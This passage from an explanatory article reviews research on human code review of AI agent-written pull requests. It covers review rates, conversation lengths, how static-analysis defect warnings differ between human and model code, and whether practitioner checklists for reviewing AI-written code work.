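In projects with both agent-written and human-written code, people took part in review about equally often for each. The high overall share of agent-written pull requests with no recorded review comes mainly from other projects, where it was 74%. Whether people take part therefore seems to depend more on the kind of project than on who wrote the code. In the projects with both kinds of code, people made fewer comments of their own on agent-written code, but Duma and colleagues did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

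The 61% also includes pull requests that someone read and approved without commenting, because the researchers could not distinguish these from unread ones. The figure may also be out of date. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 toward the human-written rate, which held steady at about 14%, by early 2026. But they warn that such comparisons can reverse depending on whether the developer who invoked the agent counts as an independent reviewer. They also cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both trends could be real, with more pull requests getting some review while each review becomes less thorough.

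When people do comment on an agent's work, they often give an agent instructions. In the shared projects, such commands made up 26% of human comments on agent-written pull requests and 2% on human-written ones. Duma and colleagues describe this as steering rather than evaluation, but their classification can't separate the two very well. It counts a comment as steering if it contains an agent's name together with a verb such as "fix" or "test". The comment "@copilot fix the case where the list divides evenly" would therefore count as steering, although the writer must have found a defect. A bare "lgtm" ("looks good to me") counts as human review even if the writer read nothing.

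### What longer conversations show

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* covers 278,790 conversations attached to specific pieces of changed code in 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. Its best-known finding is that conversations were 11.8% longer when people reviewed AI-written code than when they reviewed human-written code. Only 6,519 of the conversations involved people reviewing AI-written code, as most of the dataset consists of people or AI agents reviewing human-written code.

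Conversations about human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, so the 11.8% difference amounts to only about one extra comment in every five conversations. The count also includes the agent's replies, so it doesn't establish that people worked harder. In one 16-turn conversation, a developer asked an agent to move some changes to a separate pull request. The agent offered to create one, then said it couldn't. Much of the exchange was about what the agent could do, and very little of that would help anyone find a defect.

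In a second comparison, 47.6% of conversations about human-written code led to a related code change without any exchange with an AI agent, while only 17.5% of those about agent-written code led to a change directly after the first round of human comments. This gap is less worrying than it looks, since about two-thirds of the conversations about agent-written code continued past that point, usually because the agent replied. Of the third that ended there, about half led to a change, much the same as for human-written code.

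Questions and other remarks aimed at understanding the code made up 31% of people's opening comments on human-written code, but only 17% of those on agent-written code. People more often suggested a change without asking anything or pointing out a weakness when the code was agent-written (33%, against 12% for human-written code). Perhaps they see little point in asking an agent for its reasons. If so, they lose one way experienced reviewers learn what a change is supposed to do.

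None of these numbers measures how many defects reviewers missed. Suppose two pull requests each receive two comments, each about a different defect. If the first contains two defects and the second contains ten, the reviewers found all the defects in the first and 20% in the second, but the comment counts are identical. A longer discussion could mean that the code was worse, that the reviewer was more careful, or that the agent misunderstood a request. The repository studies also don't record whether anyone used a reading method, so they can't compare methods even indirectly.

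### How defects in AI-written code differ

Checklists are usually based on past defects, which until recently were nearly all human mistakes. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) argue in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* that if AI-written code differs systematically from human-written code, existing review heuristics are "aimed at the wrong targets". To look for differences, they collected 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C, then had language models write their own version of each from its description and signature (its name and parameters). They then ran static-analysis tools, which search code for suspicious patterns without executing it.

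The models' functions were about half as long as the human ones and had fewer branches. Warnings about human-written code often concerned complicated control flow in Java and the use of members that a class marks as internal in Python. Warnings about AI-written code more often concerned simple, repeated problems, such as unused parameters and leftover debugging print statements.

The security results depended on the programming language. In Python, the tools flagged possible command injection, where an attacker's input could run as a system command, about 2,200 times in human-written code and between 7,300 and 13,400 times in each model's code. In C, human-written code had more high-severity warnings about memory safety.

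A warning is not the same as a functional defect, and the choice of what to count can reverse the comparison. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025), in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, an earlier version of the study covering Python and Java, point out that one rule produced 47% of the warnings about human-written Python. The rule objects to using internal members, which programmers often do on purpose. Here are the Python results for people and ChatGPT, with rates per line calculated from the average function lengths:

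| | Human | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| All warnings | 429,247 | 185,110 |
| Without the internal-member rule | 226,988 | 178,002 |
| The same, per 1,000 lines of code | about 62 | about 92 |

People look more than twice as error-prone as ChatGPT on the first count, but ChatGPT has about 50% more warnings on the last. Neither count measures how often the functions return wrong results. Static analysis would probably report nothing about `last_page`, and many of the functions it does flag work correctly.

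Some of the differences probably come from the study's design. The human authors could see a whole project, but the models were given only a description and a signature. If the description doesn't explain what a parameter is for, a model can easily leave it unused. A coding agent that can inspect the project should be less likely to make this mistake.

The models also differed greatly from one another. In Python, the tools reported about 27,000 unused parameters in human-written code, 33,000 in ChatGPT's and 213,000 in Qwen2.5-Coder's. "AI mistakes" may therefore be too broad a category for a checklist. These models are also old, since ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 in this comparison. Improta and colleagues also tested the much newer Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks and got defect warnings on about two-thirds of them. But they chose those tasks from the ones most prone to problems, so the result does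 not show how often the model's ordinary code triggers warnings.

Other evidence suggests that the kinds of defect overlap considerably. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 126 studies and concluded that most categories of bug in AI-written code also occur in human-written code. Functional bugs appeared in 83% of the studies, but this is weak evidence of what share of all bugs were functional. The most distinctive cause was hallucination, such as when a model calls a function or library that doesn't exist, but few of the studies had traced bugs to it. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* also found that the kinds of defect people pointed out differed only slightly between agent-written and human-written code.

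It therefore seems unnecessary to discard a checklist because people's mistakes inspired it. A question about array boundaries or error handling is still relevant when a model wrote the code. A few changes do seem worthwhile:

- **Leave unused parameters to automated tools.** They find these more cheaply than people do. A reviewer is needed to decide whether an unused parameter is harmless or means that the function ignores part of the request.
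- **Ask whether each unfamiliar library call does what the code assumes.** Running the code will usually expose a function that doesn't exist, but it may not expose a real function that behaves slightly differently.
- **Ask which inputs and failures the code doesn't handle.** Improta and colleagues suspect that the models' functions are shorter partly because they omit error handling and checks on parameters, though they did not measure this directly.

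A team should also update the list when it changes models. Fagan's inspectors worked from a ranking of the errors found in recent inspections, and a team could do the same with its own AI-written code.

### The checklists that practitioners recommend

Many practitioners already recommend rules for reviewing AI-written code. The writing that Agarwal and colleagues analysed includes nine rules for high-volume review, and a requirement that people write all security-related code and a lead engineer review it. One writer describes spending 45 minutes reviewing code for bugs, edge cases and departures from the team's standards. Another claims that reviewers will find more in a few hours with the right checklist than in weeks of general review.

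This last claim is far more optimistic than the results of the experiments on checklists. Agarwal and colleagues note that their sources include vendors promoting products and that AI systems may have written some of the documents, so the number of people who recommend a checklist is poor evidence that it works.

Some of the advice also conflicts. Many practitioners want reviewers to stop reading every line and concentrate on intent and architecture, because agents produce too much code to read in full. Agarwal and colleagues propose that this would leave teams with less understanding of their own code, even when reviewers pay close attention. Reviewers would also miss the error in `last_page`, whose intent is sound. Other practitioners recommend treating all AI-written code with suspicion, which could make reviewers read more carefully or just raise the number of false alarms.

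Other lists help reviewers decide whether a pull request deserves a review. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners, who were more willing to review an AI-written pull request if it had a limited scope, a reason grounded in the project and evidence of testing beyond the automatic checks. They also wanted a person who would answer questions and take responsibility for the code after the merge. These conditions could help reviewers indirectly by giving them the context that experienced reviewers look for first, but a change that meets all of them can still contain a serious defect.

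Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Hora and Robbes that found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub projects. Of these policies, 74% required human involvement and 51% required contributors to disclose their use of AI.

Nobody seems to have tested any of these lists by comparing the defects that reviewers of AI-written code find with and without it. The advice that Gonçalves and colleagues drew from their experts, such as starting with the core of a change, has not been tested this way either. One reason may be the number of changes required. Detecting the rise from 40% to 55% used as an example earlier would take about 170 defects in each group. If one pull request in five contains a serious defect, each group needs about 850 pull requests, and the testers also need some way to find the defects that the first reviewers missed. Few teams could do this, but a company that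 merges thousands of AI-written changes a week could assign its checklist at random and have a second person carefully read a sample from each group.
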